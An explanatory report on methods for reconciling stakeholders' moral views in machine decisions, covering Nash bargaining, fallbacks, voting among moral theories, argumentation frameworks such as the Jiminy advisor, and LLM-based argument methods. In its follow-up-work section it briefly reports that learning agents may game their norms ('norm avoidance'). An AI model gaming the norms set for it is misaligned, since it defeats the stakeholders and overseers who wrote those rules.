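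Suppose the hospital has an old policy of first come, first served, and will keep it if the agents can't agree. The first agent scores the old policy at 0 and the second scores it at 3.5. X is no longer a possible deal, because the second agent would do better by refusing it. Compared with the old policy, Y gives the agents gains of 6 and 0.5, with a product of 3. Z gives them gains of 1 and 4.5, with a product of 4.5, so Z wins. The first agent's score has dropped from 6 to 1, even though the agents' moral views and the three policies haven't changed.

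Choosing the fallback, which is what happens if the parties don't agree, is a moral decision. Using the law or current practice as the fallback favors whoever already likes it, because they can turn down more offers and will get a better deal.

### Nash's conditions and a rival solution

Nash didn't just propose the product. He proved that it is the only solution that meets a short list of conditions. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, which asks how agents who can't communicate might still reach a compromise, sets out a standard version:

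- Individual rationality: nobody ends up below the fallback.
- Pareto optimality: no available outcome would be better for somebody and at least as good for everybody else.
- Invariance: adding a constant to one agent's scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change the outcome.
- Anonymity: swapping the agents' labels makes no difference.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear, but the solution and the fallback remain, the solution stays the same.

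Without anonymity, the agents can have different weights, which leads to the formula with exponents. The last condition has the same name as one of Arrow's, but Arrow's compares situations with the same options and different rankings, while Nash's is about removing options.

A model of haggling also supports the Nash solution. In this model, two agents take turns making offers, and each refusal carries a small risk that the talks collapse for good. Economists showed in the 1980s that if both agents play as well as they can, their deal approaches the Nash solution as that risk shrinks to zero.

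In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the independence condition with one requiring, roughly, that an agent not lose out when its best possible result improves. Their solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose two agents are dividing 10 million dollars between two health programmes. Each agent scores one point for every million that goes to its own programme, and if they don't agree, nobody gets anything. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both split the money equally. If the second programme can use at most 5 million, the Nash solution is still an equal split, because the limit removes only options that it hadn't chosen. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution now gives the first programme about 6.7 million and the second about 3.3 million, so that each agent gets two thirds of its maximum.

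People disagree about which of these is fairer. Treutlein thinks fairness means dividing the gains equally, or according to differences in power, and doesn't see why an agent should get more because its best possible outcome is better. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also gives stakeholders a reason to propose options that they would love and nobody else would accept. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see some merit in the idea that a party's aspirations should count, and say it applies about as well to moral theories as to people.

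### Compromises and coin tosses

Nash's proof assumes that the agents can also agree on lotteries, and this changes the hospital example. With the idle ventilators as the fallback, a lottery that gives X five chances in nine and Z four has an expected score of 6 for the first agent, the same as Y, and about 4.1 for the second, slightly more than Y. The lottery with the highest product of expected scores gives X a 52 percent chance, and its product is about 24.8, compared with 24 for Y. The agents would therefore reject the compromise policy and choose between their favourites by a nearly even lottery. If the second agent had scored Y at 5 instead of 4, no lottery would have beaten it.

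Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise an objection to the Nash product using the example of a donor who can't decide between fighting poverty and helping animals. Many people in this position feel they should split the money, and the Nash product seems to explain why. But it is just as favourable to tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving all the money to one cause. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be equally happy with the coin toss.

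If there are only two options, and the fallback gives each agent its worst score, the Nash solution is always a lottery with the agents' weights as the odds. So if two equally weighted agents disagree about whether Ana or Ben should get the last ventilator, bargaining produces a coin toss, however high the stakes are under either agent's moral view. This may well be the right answer, but a hospital could reach it without software agents. Bargaining is more useful when there is a third option that both agents find acceptable.

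*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes a case in which ten giraffes are in one flooding mineshaft and twenty canaries are in another. You can block one shaft with bricks and save the animals in it, or leave both alone, in which case six giraffes and twelve canaries survive. You are torn between two moral views. One counts all these lives equally, which favours saving the canaries, and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe, which favours saving the giraffes. Dividing the bricks evenly between the shafts would kill all the animals, because the water would wash the debris into both. Leaving the shafts alone is second best on both views, and it has the highest Nash product if the fallback is that all the animals die.

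### What happens if moral theories don't agree?

When two people bargain, there is usually a fallback, meaning an outcome that will follow if they fail to agree. When one person weighs several moral theories, the bargaining is only a metaphor, so no such outcome exists. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept this and say that the task is to choose whichever fallback makes the method work well. They list several candidates.

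One possible fallback is the lowest score that each theory gives to any available option. In the hospital example, this is (1, 1). X and Z then leave one agent with no gain, so Y is the choice if lotteries are excluded. Another is the "random dictator", a lottery that picks each theory's top-ranked option with probability equal to the credence in that theory. This puts the fallback at (5.5, 4.5), and none of the three policies is at least that good for both agents, so the only deal left is the lottery itself. A third possible fallback comes from outside the bargain, such as doing nothing, or doing whatever would be best if morality were set aside. All three fallbacks sound reasonable, but they lead to different decisions.

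For decisions about money, there is a more natural answer. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, gives each theory a share of the person's resources in proportion to credence and then lets the theories' representatives bargain. If they reach no deal, each representative spends its own share as it likes. Kaczmarek and colleagues use an example to show why the representatives would want to do better than this. Jane is torn between a view on which creating happy people is good and a view on which it is bad. One representative would spend its half of her savings on fertility treatment and the other on contraception, so the two donations would cancel out. On both views, buying mosquito nets for children at risk of malaria would be better than this, though not the best option. If the representatives can make a binding deal, all the money goes to the nets.

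This doesn't carry over easily to triage, because nobody can use half a ventilator. A hospital could divide a month's worth of intensive care beds among the moral views, but it would still have to decide how many beds each deserved.

When the agents represent people who could walk away, the fallback protects them from deals that leave them worse off. In Treutlein's example, two parties each score 0 if they act alone. A method that rescales their scores by variance and adds them up picks an outcome in which one party gains 3 and the other loses 1. A rational party wouldn't agree to that loss, because it would do better alone. Moral theories can't leave the person who is unsure about them, and patients often can't leave a hospital, so it is less clear that they need this protection, or that a party should get more because it could leave.

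The fallback can also reward threats. Treutlein discusses a version in which each party chooses in advance what it will do if the talks fail, to improve its bargaining position. This can leave one party worse off than if nobody had bargained. A designer can prevent this by fixing the fallback before the agents start, instead of letting them choose it.

### Views that refuse to trade

If we add up scores, a theory with a tiny credence can determine a decision when the stakes it assigns are enormous. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects don't feel anything. But there are about 10¹⁹ insects, so even a very small credence that they do feel is enough to make her spend nearly all her time and money on them. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. The Nash product is more resistant to it, because multiplying a theory's scores by a trillion doesn't change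 which option wins. In the parliament, too, an unlikely theory has few delegates however much is at stake.

An agent with very little weight can still have a veto if it accepts only one outcome. Suppose a hospital agent with a weight of 0.01 represents the view that doctors must never take a ventilator away from a patient. It scores a policy that bans this at 1 and every other policy at 0. The other agent has a weight of 0.99 and scores the ban at 1 and its favourite policy at 10. Both agents score the fallback at 0. The favourite policy gives the first agent no gain, so the weighted product of the two agents' gains is 0, and the ban wins with a product of 1.

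Letting the agents agree on a lottery removes most of this power, because the ban then has only about a 1 percent chance of being chosen. A designer who rules out lotteries, perhaps because patients would find them distasteful, should therefore be careful about using the Nash product with agents that regard some things as absolutely forbidden.

An unlikely theory can also determine the choice if the fallback is terrible according to the more likely theory. Suppose a theory with a credence of 99 percent scores option A at 1 and option B at 0, while a theory with a credence of 1 percent scores A at 0 and B at 1. If the fallback scores −200 on the first theory and −0.1 on the second, the product is higher for B. Choosing B over A lowers the first theory's gain over the fallback only from 201 to 200, but it multiplies the second theory's gain by eleven, from 0.1 to 1.1. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt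 work out the general condition for this and say it is unclear whether real cases meet it, partly because it is unclear what the fallback is. They also aren't sure that fanaticism is always a mistake.

### Which options, and how many decisions?

A bad option that nobody would choose can affect the result. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's cases, Abdullah has four grant applications and is torn between the view that all sentient animals matter and the view that only humans do.

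| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor people | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Fighting a disease that harms people and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah gives both views equal weight and uses the lowest score on each view as the fallback. Without the rat experiment, the fallback is (10, 0) and the project against disease has the highest Nash product. With the rat experiment, the fallback drops to (−50, 0) and the cash programme has the highest product, beating the project against disease by 600 to 585. That seems absurd, because the experiment was never going to be chosen. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt recommend that the fallback calculation leave out any option that is worse than another on one view and no better on the other, which restores the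 original answer. They point out that the same repair works for variance normalisation, so neither method has an advantage here.

A harder question is where one decision ends and the next begins. Suppose Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to work on preventing human extinction. On one of her two moral theories, it matters most that the money goes to preventing extinction, and killing the one is slightly better. On the other, it matters most that she doesn't kill, and helping the homeless is slightly better. If she treats the choices as separate bargains between equally weighted theories, each becomes a coin toss, and the expected score is 0 on both theories. If she treats them as one bargain with four options, each theory prevails on the issue that matters more to it. She lets the two die and gives the money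 to preventing extinction, which scores 9 on both theories.

Bundling decisions is clearly better for everyone in this case, and it is the main way that bargaining takes the stakes into account. But nobody can put a lifetime of decisions into one negotiation, so somebody has to choose which ones to bundle, and that choice may affect the result. Newberry and Ord face the same problem with their parliament, and suggest using common sense about when to convene it. For a hospital, it would make sense to have agents negotiate a policy for a whole season rather than bargain over each patient, since the agents could then trade and patients would know the rules in advance.

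Because of these problems, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, one that rescales the theories' scores. The final version of their paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves open which approach is better.

### Learning agents in trolley problems

In Ecoffet and Lehman's Nash voting, each theory's agent has a limited budget of votes, which it can cast for or against each action. The program weights the votes by credence and carries out the action with the highest total. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy, and it doesn't use the Nash product.

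The experiments took place in small grid worlds. In the simplest one, a trolley will hit several people unless the machine reaches a switch and diverts it towards one bystander. The utilitarian agent counts all the harm, while the deontological agent counts only harm that the machine causes. Whichever theory had more credence won, regardless of how many people were on the track, although the utilitarian agent would be expected to need less credence when there were more. There was only one decision, so both agents had every reason to use all their votes on it. When Ecoffet and Lehman put two trolley problems in a row and hid the stakes of the second, the agents saved some votes if the first was relatively unimportant, and the stakes began to have some effect.

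A second experiment added a compromise. The machine could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing and let it hit a larger number. The utilitarian agent scored pushing at −1, diverting at −2, and doing nothing at −1 for each person hit. The deontological agent scored the three actions at −4, −1 and 0. Nash voting practically never chose to divert the trolley, although that looks like a sensible middle way. Maximising the Nash product would have selected it. With ten people on the track and each agent's worst score as the fallback, diverting gives gains of 8 and 3, while each of the other actions gives one agent no gain.

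Ecoffet and Lehman found that the compromise did sometimes appear when they trained the agents against opponents whose theory the agents didn't know. This is a problem for Bostrom's trick, in which delegates bargain because they don't realise that the option with the most votes always wins. Newberry and Ord say we can stipulate that the delegates don't know this rule. That works in a thought experiment, but agents that learn from experience might discover the rule.

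Variance voting does not let the agents vote strategically. It takes estimates of how good each action will be in the long run, given what the machine is likely to do afterwards, and normalises them by their variance across all the situations the machine encounters. An unusually important decision therefore has more influence than an ordinary one. In the experiments, variance voting responded to the number of people on the track and chose the compromise when the two credences were similar.

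The weakness of rescaling each theory's scores to a common spread appeared when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button, which an agent following either theory would never press. The utilitarian agent scored it at −300 and the deontological agent at −10. Consider a simplified version with five people on the main track, one on the side track, and scores rescaled for this case alone. Without the button, the two theories have equal and opposite influence on whether to divert the trolley. With it, the utilitarian scores are so spread out that rescaling almost erases the difference between one death and five, and the deontological theory has nearly eight times as much influence. Ecoffet and Lehman noted that one could delete the button from the list of options, but they didn't see how to extend this to more complicated cases. Takeshita and colleagues later used the same kind of rescaling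 with language models.

### Do people prefer the product?

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked participants to imagine that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, and to choose the "best compromise". Each proposal would affect three equally large groups. It might shorten the wait for an appointment, cut travel time, make visits cheaper or add years of life. In one scenario, one proposal saved the three groups 1, 101 and 101 dollars per visit, and another saved each group 51 dollars. The first has the larger sum, 203 against 153, but the second has a much larger product.

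Four groups of 102 US adults each saw the numbers, either alone or with a bar chart whose area showed the sum, a three-dimensional chart whose volume showed the product, or both charts. Where the two rules disagreed, people with charts, including those who saw only the chart of the sum, chose the option with the highest product 67 to 76 percent of the time and the option with the highest sum 11 to 18 percent of the time. With numbers alone, they chose the option with the highest product 54 percent of the time and the option with the highest sum 17 percent of the time. People also preferred the product to maximin and to a version of the sum with a penalty for inequality, wherever these gave different answers.

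The result with numbers alone is less reliable than it looks. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42 percent of people without charts chose it, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing. Many of them seem to have found the task confusing. The scenarios also involved easier choices than deciding who would die. Every group gained something from every proposal, and the fallback was always the same. The study is good evidence that people dislike compromises that leave one group with almost nothing, but weaker evidence on whether they would accept the Nash product in triage.

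Moore and colleagues gave the same problems to language models, with written descriptions of the calculations in place of charts. GPT-4 also preferred the product when the rules disagreed. When the rules agreed in the main set of scenarios, humans chose the option both rules selected more often than chance in every condition, but GPT-4 did so only when it had a description of the product. On a second set with more varied numbers, GPT-4 did better than chance throughout. Claude 3 behaved much like GPT-4, and smaller models' choices were closer to chance. These models are several generations old, so the results may not apply to current ones.

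The choice of rule may not matter often. Moore and colleagues estimated how often the sum and the product would disagree in three existing datasets. The figure was about 1.5 percent for a collection of everyday dilemmas and the values relevant to them, and 0.7 percent for the Moral Machine, a large online survey about self-driving cars. They call these ballpark figures because the results depend heavily on how one turns moral judgments into scores.

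### Agents that disagree about the facts

So far the agents have disagreed only about values. If two agents also disagree about how likely Ana is to survive, a fixed set of weights is no longer good enough. Critch (2017) proved this in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* for two parties who build a machine to act for both of them.

In Critch's example, the owners of a robot are about to receive a cake. Each scores a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. One is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and the other is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. But they could tell the robot to give the whole cake to the first owner if it looks red and to the second if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan before they see the cake, even though one of them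 will get none.

When the parties have different beliefs, a machine can be Pareto optimal, as each party judges by its own beliefs, only if it keeps adjusting their weights. It has to multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the machine has observed. In effect, the parties bet influence on their predictions, and each is happy to do so because it expects to be right. If they have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the machine maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

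In a hospital, this would let a mistake about medicine reduce an agent's influence over moral questions. Suppose two agents start with equal weights, and one believes that a certain kind of patient has a 70 percent chance of recovering on a ventilator, while the other believes the chance is 50 percent. If seven of the first ten patients recover, the first agent's weight rises to 69 percent. If 70 of the first 100 recover, it rises to more than 99.9 percent. The second agent would then have practically no influence, even if it was the only one representing people with long illnesses.

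Critch's theorem doesn't imply that a hospital should do this. It describes what the agents would agree to if they cared only about their own expected scores, and Pareto optimality is a weak standard, which a machine can meet by serving one party and ignoring the other. The theorem also assumes that the agents know about each other's beliefs and have decided not to change their own. Critch lists several problems to solve before anyone could use it for real negotiations, including how to respect each party's fallback and how to stop parties from lying about their beliefs. Agents in a hospital usually have access to the same patient records, so they would do better to compare evidence first to settle their disagreement about survival, then bargain only over what is left.

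## How can stakeholders' agents argue their way to an agreement?

Argumentation lets agents point out that another agent's score rests on a mistake, which they can't do when they bargain by comparing the scores of possible deals. Suppose one agent wants Carla to get the hospital's last ventilator because she arrived first, and another wants Ana to get it because she has the best chance of recovering. If the first agent points out that Ana's chance was calculated from another patient's scan, the case for Ana fails, and the agents don't have to weigh survival against order of arrival.

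In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a theory of which arguments to accept when some of them attack others. Researchers call it abstract argumentation, because it ignores the content of the arguments and uses only the list of attacks. Suppose the hospital's agents put forward four arguments:

- A: Carla should get the ventilator, because she arrived first.
- B: Ana should get the ventilator, because she has the best chance of recovering.
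- C: The estimate of Ana's chance is worthless, because it comes from another patient's scan.
- D: The scan is Ana's, because the radiologist has checked it.

Arguments A and B attack each other, C attacks B, and D attacks C. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. It defends an argument if every attacker of that argument is attacked by some member of the set. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. Roughly, someone could hold all the arguments in an admissible set at once and answer every objection to them.

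Before anyone puts forward D, nothing attacks C, so the agents accept it. C defeats B, the only argument that attacks A, so they accept A as well, and Carla gets the ventilator. Once someone puts forward D, the set {A, C} is still conflict-free, but nothing in it attacks D, so it no longer defends C. The agents accept D and reject C, which leaves A and B attacking each other. Both {A, D} and {B, D} are now admissible.

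An extension is a set of arguments that the agents can accept together, and it can be defined in several ways. A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains, so {A, D} and {B, D} are both preferred. The grounded extension is more cautious. The procedure for finding it accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats with the remaining arguments until nothing changes. Here the result is {D}, so the agents get no recommendation for either patient. A graph can have several preferred extensions, which may conflict, but it has exactly one grounded extension. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, notes that a computer can find the grounded extension in polynomial time, which makes it practical for large graphs.

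Neither definition considers how many agents make an argument. If ten more agents repeated B, {A, D} would be just as acceptable as before. The theory also doesn't resolve the voting cycle among Ana, Ben and Carla. If the argument for Ana attacks the one for Ben, which attacks the one for Carla, which in turn attacks the one for Ana, then defending any of the three requires accepting another that conflicts with it, so the only admissible set is the empty one.

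### Stakeholders as sets of rules

In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) used this theory to design the moral council mentioned earlier. Stakeholders can't be on call whenever a smart speaker or a car faces a dilemma, so each writes down in advance the rules its agent will argue from.

Each stakeholder has a normative system made up of three kinds of rules, or norms. Regulative norms create obligations. Constitutive norms define what counts as what. For example, they can specify that a signature counts as a contract when it is on a document that states the terms, but not when it is on a blank sheet. Permissive norms make exceptions, such as allowing a professional to break a client's confidence if the client is a danger to others. An argument is a chain that starts from observed facts and applies norms until it reaches a conclusion. Facts override everything they conflict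 with except permissions, and both permissions and the results of constitutive norms override obligations.

The advisor first checks whether the situation is morally sensitive, which it is if the facts meet all the conditions of at least one regulative or constitutive norm. If not, the machine follows its ordinary program. Otherwise, the advisor looks for an available action that is acceptable under every stakeholder's norms. Liao and colleagues give the example of a building system that detects smoke in a hospital and can either sound the fire alarm or alert the nurses. If all the stakeholders' norms favour the alarm, the system sounds it. The advisor builds a graph of arguments only when no action satisfies everybody.

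In the paper's main example, a smart speaker in a Norwegian home has overheard signs of a serious threat to society. The stakeholders are the law, the household and the manufacturer, and each has two norms.

| Stakeholder | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Law | the manufacturer made the speaker | the speaker should comply with the law |
| Law | the manufacturer does business in Norway | it should comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law |
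| Household | the speaker collects user data | it should protect users' privacy |
| Household | the speaker finds a threat | it should report the threat to the authorities |
| Manufacturer | the speaker finds a threat | it should collect data without asking permission |
| Manufacturer | the company is registered in Norway | this counts as doing business in Norway |

The advisor also needs a single list, shared by all the stakeholders, of which conclusions conflict. Some conflicts run in only one direction. For instance, the conclusion to protect privacy attacks the conclusion to report the threat, but not vice versa.

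### Three attempts to settle the speaker's dilemma

When the advisor considers each stakeholder alone, the law's norms favour complying with the law, the manufacturer's favour collecting data, and the household's favour privacy. The household also has an argument for reporting, but its argument for privacy defeats it. All three demands conflict with one another. The law's GDPR norm has no effect yet because the law's own rules don't establish that the company does business in Norway.

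The advisor first tries to resolve the conflict by putting all the existing arguments into one graph. Privacy and legal compliance attack each other, as do privacy and collecting data. Collecting data also attacks legal compliance, but legal compliance does not attack collecting data. This graph has two preferred extensions. In one, the speaker collects data without permission and reports the threat. In the other, it protects privacy. The conflict remains, and neither option now includes complying with the law.

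This strange result comes from the list of conflicts. If the conflict between collecting data and complying with the law ran both ways, there would be a third preferred extension, in which the speaker complies with the law and reports the threat. So whoever writes the list strongly influences the outcome, even though the list looks like a technical detail.

Next, the advisor combines the stakeholders' norms, so that one argument can use rules from several stakeholders. The manufacturer's norm establishes that a company registered in Norway does business there, and the law's norm then requires it to comply with the GDPR. This new argument and the argument for collecting data attack each other. Combining the norms has made the disagreement worse, because there are now three preferred extensions: comply with the law and the GDPR and report the threat; collect data and report the threat; or comply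 with the GDPR and protect privacy.

Pooling can also help. Liao and colleagues replace the GDPR norm in the example with a permission for companies doing business in Norway not to protect users' privacy. The combined argument now ends in a permission, which in their model defeats both the privacy argument and the argument for collecting data. In the only preferred extension left, the speaker complies with the law and reports the threat.

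If pooling fails, as it does in the original example, the advisor applies its own rules about whose norms prevail. In this case, the law takes priority over the manufacturer if the speaker collects data, and over the household if there is a threat. If there is no threat, the household takes priority over the law. These priorities remove the attacks on the law's arguments and add an attack from legal compliance on data collection. Legal compliance now defeats privacy, the only objection to reporting. One extension remains, so the speaker complies with the law and the GDPR and reports the threat.

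A safeguard stops stakeholders from using the priority rules to rescue a reading of the facts after losing a dispute over it. For example, if a stakeholder argues that a remark counts as a threat and loses, it can't use that reading to trigger a rule that puts its own norms first.

Unlike in systems that negotiate only over soft ethics, the law is one stakeholder among several in this design, and its arguments can lose. Liao and colleagues deliberately avoided having the law always outrank the user or the manufacturer, partly because few people would buy a device that reported every offence. A designer who wants the law to remain binding has to add a rule that gives it priority, but a system that stops before the last step will not apply that rule.

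### Choosing between extensions by their values

An earlier version of the advisor broke ties by ranking values instead of stakeholders. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, imagined a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where it is illegal. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or call the police as well. The agents have five arguments:

- A, from the parents: this is bad behaviour, so the house should alert the parents, and then it shouldn't call the police.
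- B, from the law: this is illegal, so the house should call the police.
- C, from the manufacturer: the house should protect its customers' privacy, so it shouldn't call the police.
- D, from the child: smoking for a medical purpose doesn't count as illegal.
- E, from the sensors: the smoking is recreational.

The example shows three ways to attack an argument. A and C rebut B by contradicting its conclusion, and B rebuts them in turn. D undercuts B by denying that the conclusion follows from the facts. E undermines D by showing that D's assumption is false. This defeats D and leaves two preferred extensions: {B, E}, which supports calling the police, and {A, C, E}, which supports not calling them.

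In value-based argumentation, each argument about what to do is labelled with the values it promotes. Argument B promotes legality and health. Arguments A and C together promote responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good service to customers, and health. The system ranks the values, from highest to lowest, as legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good service and health. It must also compare sets of values, and the paper describes two ways to do this.

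Under the democratic principle, one set is at least as good as another if, for each value in the other set, it contains a value that ranks at least as high. The set for calling the police wins because it contains legality, the highest value. Under the elitist principle, one set is at least as good as another if the other set contains a value that nothing in the first set ranks below. Both sets contain health, the lowest value, so they tie and the house cannot decide.

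When the ranking is complete, as it is here, the democratic principle compares only the highest value in each set, and the elitist principle compares only the lowest. The result therefore depends on how someone labelled the arguments. An engineer's choice to include or omit an argument's least important value shouldn't determine whether the police visit a family, but here it could. If the parents' argument no longer carried the label "health", the lowest value on their side would be good service, which ranks above health. The elitist principle would then favour not calling the police, while the democratic principle would still favour calling them.

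The 2023 paper dropped the single ranking of values because people may never agree on one. Instead, its priorities between stakeholders depend on the situation, which is more flexible but requires writing more rules.

### An illustration: a car and a bus lane

The following case is invented, and applies the 2023 method to a vehicle. A self-driving car is taking a passenger with chest pain to hospital. Traffic has stopped, but the bus lane is empty. The stakeholders have these norms:

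- Law: private cars should stay out of the bus lane. However, a car on an emergency journey may use it.
- Passenger: if I have chest pain, the car should take the quickest route, which is the bus lane.
- Manufacturer: driving someone with chest pain to hospital counts as an emergency journey.

The situation is morally sensitive because it meets the conditions of several norms. The law's norms alone require the car to stay out of the lane, and the passenger's norms alone require it to enter. Combining the stakeholders' arguments in one graph doesn't resolve the conflict, because the argument for staying out and the argument for entering attack each other and each defends itself.

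Combining the norms settles the matter, because the manufacturer's definition makes this an emergency journey and the law's exception then allows the car to use the lane. A permission overrides an obligation, so the argument for staying out fails and the car takes the bus lane. It could explain its choice like this: "I used the bus lane because my passenger had chest pain and it was the quickest route. Private cars normally have to stay out, but the law makes an exception for emergencies, and the manufacturer's rules count chest pain as an emergency."

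The explanation shows that the law made an exception for emergencies, but the manufacturer decided what counted as one. If lawmakers had meant only ambulances, their rule would have produced a result they never intended. In *Advanced Intelligent Systems and Reasoning*, Pardo, van der Torre and Yu acknowledge the general problem that stakeholders don't control how the advisor uses their norms.

The lawmakers could respond by adding a norm that no private car's journey counts as an emergency. The two definitions would attack each other, and the conflict would return. A rule that puts the law above the manufacturer would settle the definition, but the law's ban and the passenger's demand would still be tied. To break that tie, the designers would need a second priority rule, between the law and the passenger, which is the moral question they started with.

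### How good are the reasons?

Liao and colleagues prove that the obligations within any one extension never contradict one another. Majority voting on separate propositions can't guarantee this, as the doctrinal paradox showed. But there may be more than one extension, so the advisor may end up with several consistent answers. If the priority rules leave a tie, Liao and colleagues suggest either letting the machine choose freely or passing on the obligations from as many compatible extensions as possible. They leave open how to choose between extensions.

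The best argument for this approach is that people can check its reasoning. The speaker reports the threat because a household norm requires it, and the privacy objection fails because privacy conflicts with complying with the law, which takes priority when there is a threat. A reader might ask why protecting privacy conflicts with complying with the law, when the same recommendation includes complying with a data protection law. They could trace that conflict to an entry in a list that the designers can change. A sum of scores would be much harder to challenge. Still, such an explanation shows only which rules produced the decision, not whether they were good rules.

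The rules also have to exist before the dilemma arises. If nobody foresaw a situation, no norm applies to it, so the test for moral sensitivity doesn't flag it and the machine follows its ordinary program without any sign that something is wrong. Liao and colleagues accept that stakeholders have to predict sensitive situations, and compare this with the law, which legislators amend when new dangers appear. In an extended abstract of the paper, they explain why designers don't simply settle these known situations before selling the machine. Stakeholders change during a machine's lifetime, and adding or removing one stakeholder's norms is easier than rewriting a merged set. They also want a record of who supported which decision.

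Alcaraz, whose doctoral thesis builds on the advisor, lists further problems. The reasoning takes a lot of computation and can't handle uncertain outcomes. In the bus-lane case, it can represent a passenger who has a dangerous condition or one who doesn't, but not a 10 percent chance of a heart attack. The method also requires stakeholders to make everything explicit, and a manufacturer may not want to reveal its business agreements. For vehicles, where time is short, Liao and colleagues suggest running the steps in order and using the best recommendation available at the deadline. In the speaker's case, a deadline after the first or second attempt would have left the conflict unresolved.

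The evidence so far consists of proofs and worked examples. Liao and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was still difficult to evaluate the shortcomings of any method of this kind, apart from the obvious engineering problems. In 2019, they had also warned that a stakeholder that writes its norms after seeing everyone else's may have an unfair advantage. Somebody also has to choose the priority rules. Liao and colleagues took these rules as given in 2023, but in 2019 they had expected certification authorities to supply the ranking of values, or users to set it where little is at stake.

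### Follow-up work and language models

In a thesis, Alcaraz tries to reduce the need for hand-written rules. One part is an algorithm that learns the exceptions to a known norm from behavioural data and turns them into a graph of arguments. Another part adapts the advisor to supervise a simulated taxi that learns by trial and error, so that the taxi can account for uncertain and delayed consequences. Alcaraz also found that such agents may learn to game their norms, and calls this norm avoidance.

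The University of Luxembourg's *A DJ for Machine Ethics* describes another project, the "Dialogue Jiminy", funded from 2025 to 2028, in which stakeholders' agents try to persuade one another instead of handing their norms to a central reasoner. In the design that Pardo and colleagues sketch, an agent can make a claim, ask why, give a reason, concede a point or withdraw one. Each agent chooses its own strategy, which gives stakeholders back some control but may also reward skilful arguers. According to the project's *Organization* page, language models will translate stakeholders' informal norms into formal rules and the results into plain English, and the researchers plan case studies on autonomous cars and food recommendations. In April 2026 the project's *Publications* page listed only the 2023 paper.

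Language models might also supply the arguments. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), models speak for three stakeholders and exchange rebuttals in ordinary prose. In ArgLLM, a model writes arguments for and against a claim and rates the strength of each from 0 to 1, but a formula determines the verdict. The formula subtracts each argument's strength from 1, multiplies the results separately for the attacking and supporting arguments, and subtracts the supporting product from the attacking product. If the difference is positive, the claim's strength rises by that fraction of its distance to 1. If it is negative, the claim's strength falls by that fraction of its distance to 0. For example, a claim that starts at 0.5, with one supporting argument of 0.8 and one attacking argument of 0.6, has a difference of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so it rises to 0.6. Unlike Dung's theory, this method gives stronger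 arguments more weight.

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) tested whether such methods improve decisions, using 2,186 true-or-false questions about the outcomes of real disputes, such as who won a debate, whether the petitioner won a Supreme Court case, and what Wikipedia's editors decided about a page. A language model was right 74.4 percent of the time when it answered directly, but only about 65 percent of the time with ArgLLM.

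Han and colleagues then built Qnt-Arg, a method that writes arguments from the point of view of each person in the dispute and starts from another model's estimate of the answer. It scored 78.4 percent, only 1.4 points more than the other model scored on its own (77.0 percent). When it started from a neutral 0.5 instead, it scored 74.8 percent, barely better than the language model alone. The formula does seem to help, because a language model that judged the same arguments without it scored 73.9 percent, or 75.1 percent when it was also given the graph and the strengths.

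Results on these questions are only indirect evidence about moral decisions, because the questions have known answers and concern who prevailed rather than who was right. The effect of the arguments also depended on the first estimate, which would matter in a hospital. They helped most when the estimate was close to even, but when it already strongly favored one answer, they corrected 25 errors and introduced 33 new ones.

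## How do robots and vehicles negotiate on behalf of their users?

Each of the two cars in the hospital car park has to rely on what the other transmits about its passenger, whereas Jiminy can reason over every stakeholder's norms at once. In the 2023 proposal for this case by Memon, Scoccia and colleagues, each passenger uploads an "ethical profile" from a phone, which ranks moral principles by importance. The cars then exchange offers that set out what each car would do, and each car judges an offer by the principles the offer would respect or violate.

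If every option violates at least one of the passenger's principles, the car should violate whatever matters least, but there are several ways to work out what that is. Suppose a passenger prioritises emergencies, then elderly people, then parents of small children. One offer respects only the first principle, and another respects only the second and third. A "more qualitative" tactic favours the first offer because it protects the most important principle, while a "more quantitative" tactic favours the second because it protects more principles. Two cars with the same profile could therefore make different choices if their designers gave them different tactics.

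### Grades, conditions and offers

RobEthiChor, which Memon and colleagues later built and tested on robots, uses grades instead of a ranked list. Its main example is an airport where robots take passengers to their gates in wheelchairs, and each lift has room for only one wheelchair and its robot. Passengers use an app to grade "dispositions", such as giving precedence to elderly people, from 1 to 5. The grades can depend on the place. A passenger called Alice gives injured people a 3 in airports and a 4 in hospitals, and gives people in an emergency a 5 in both.

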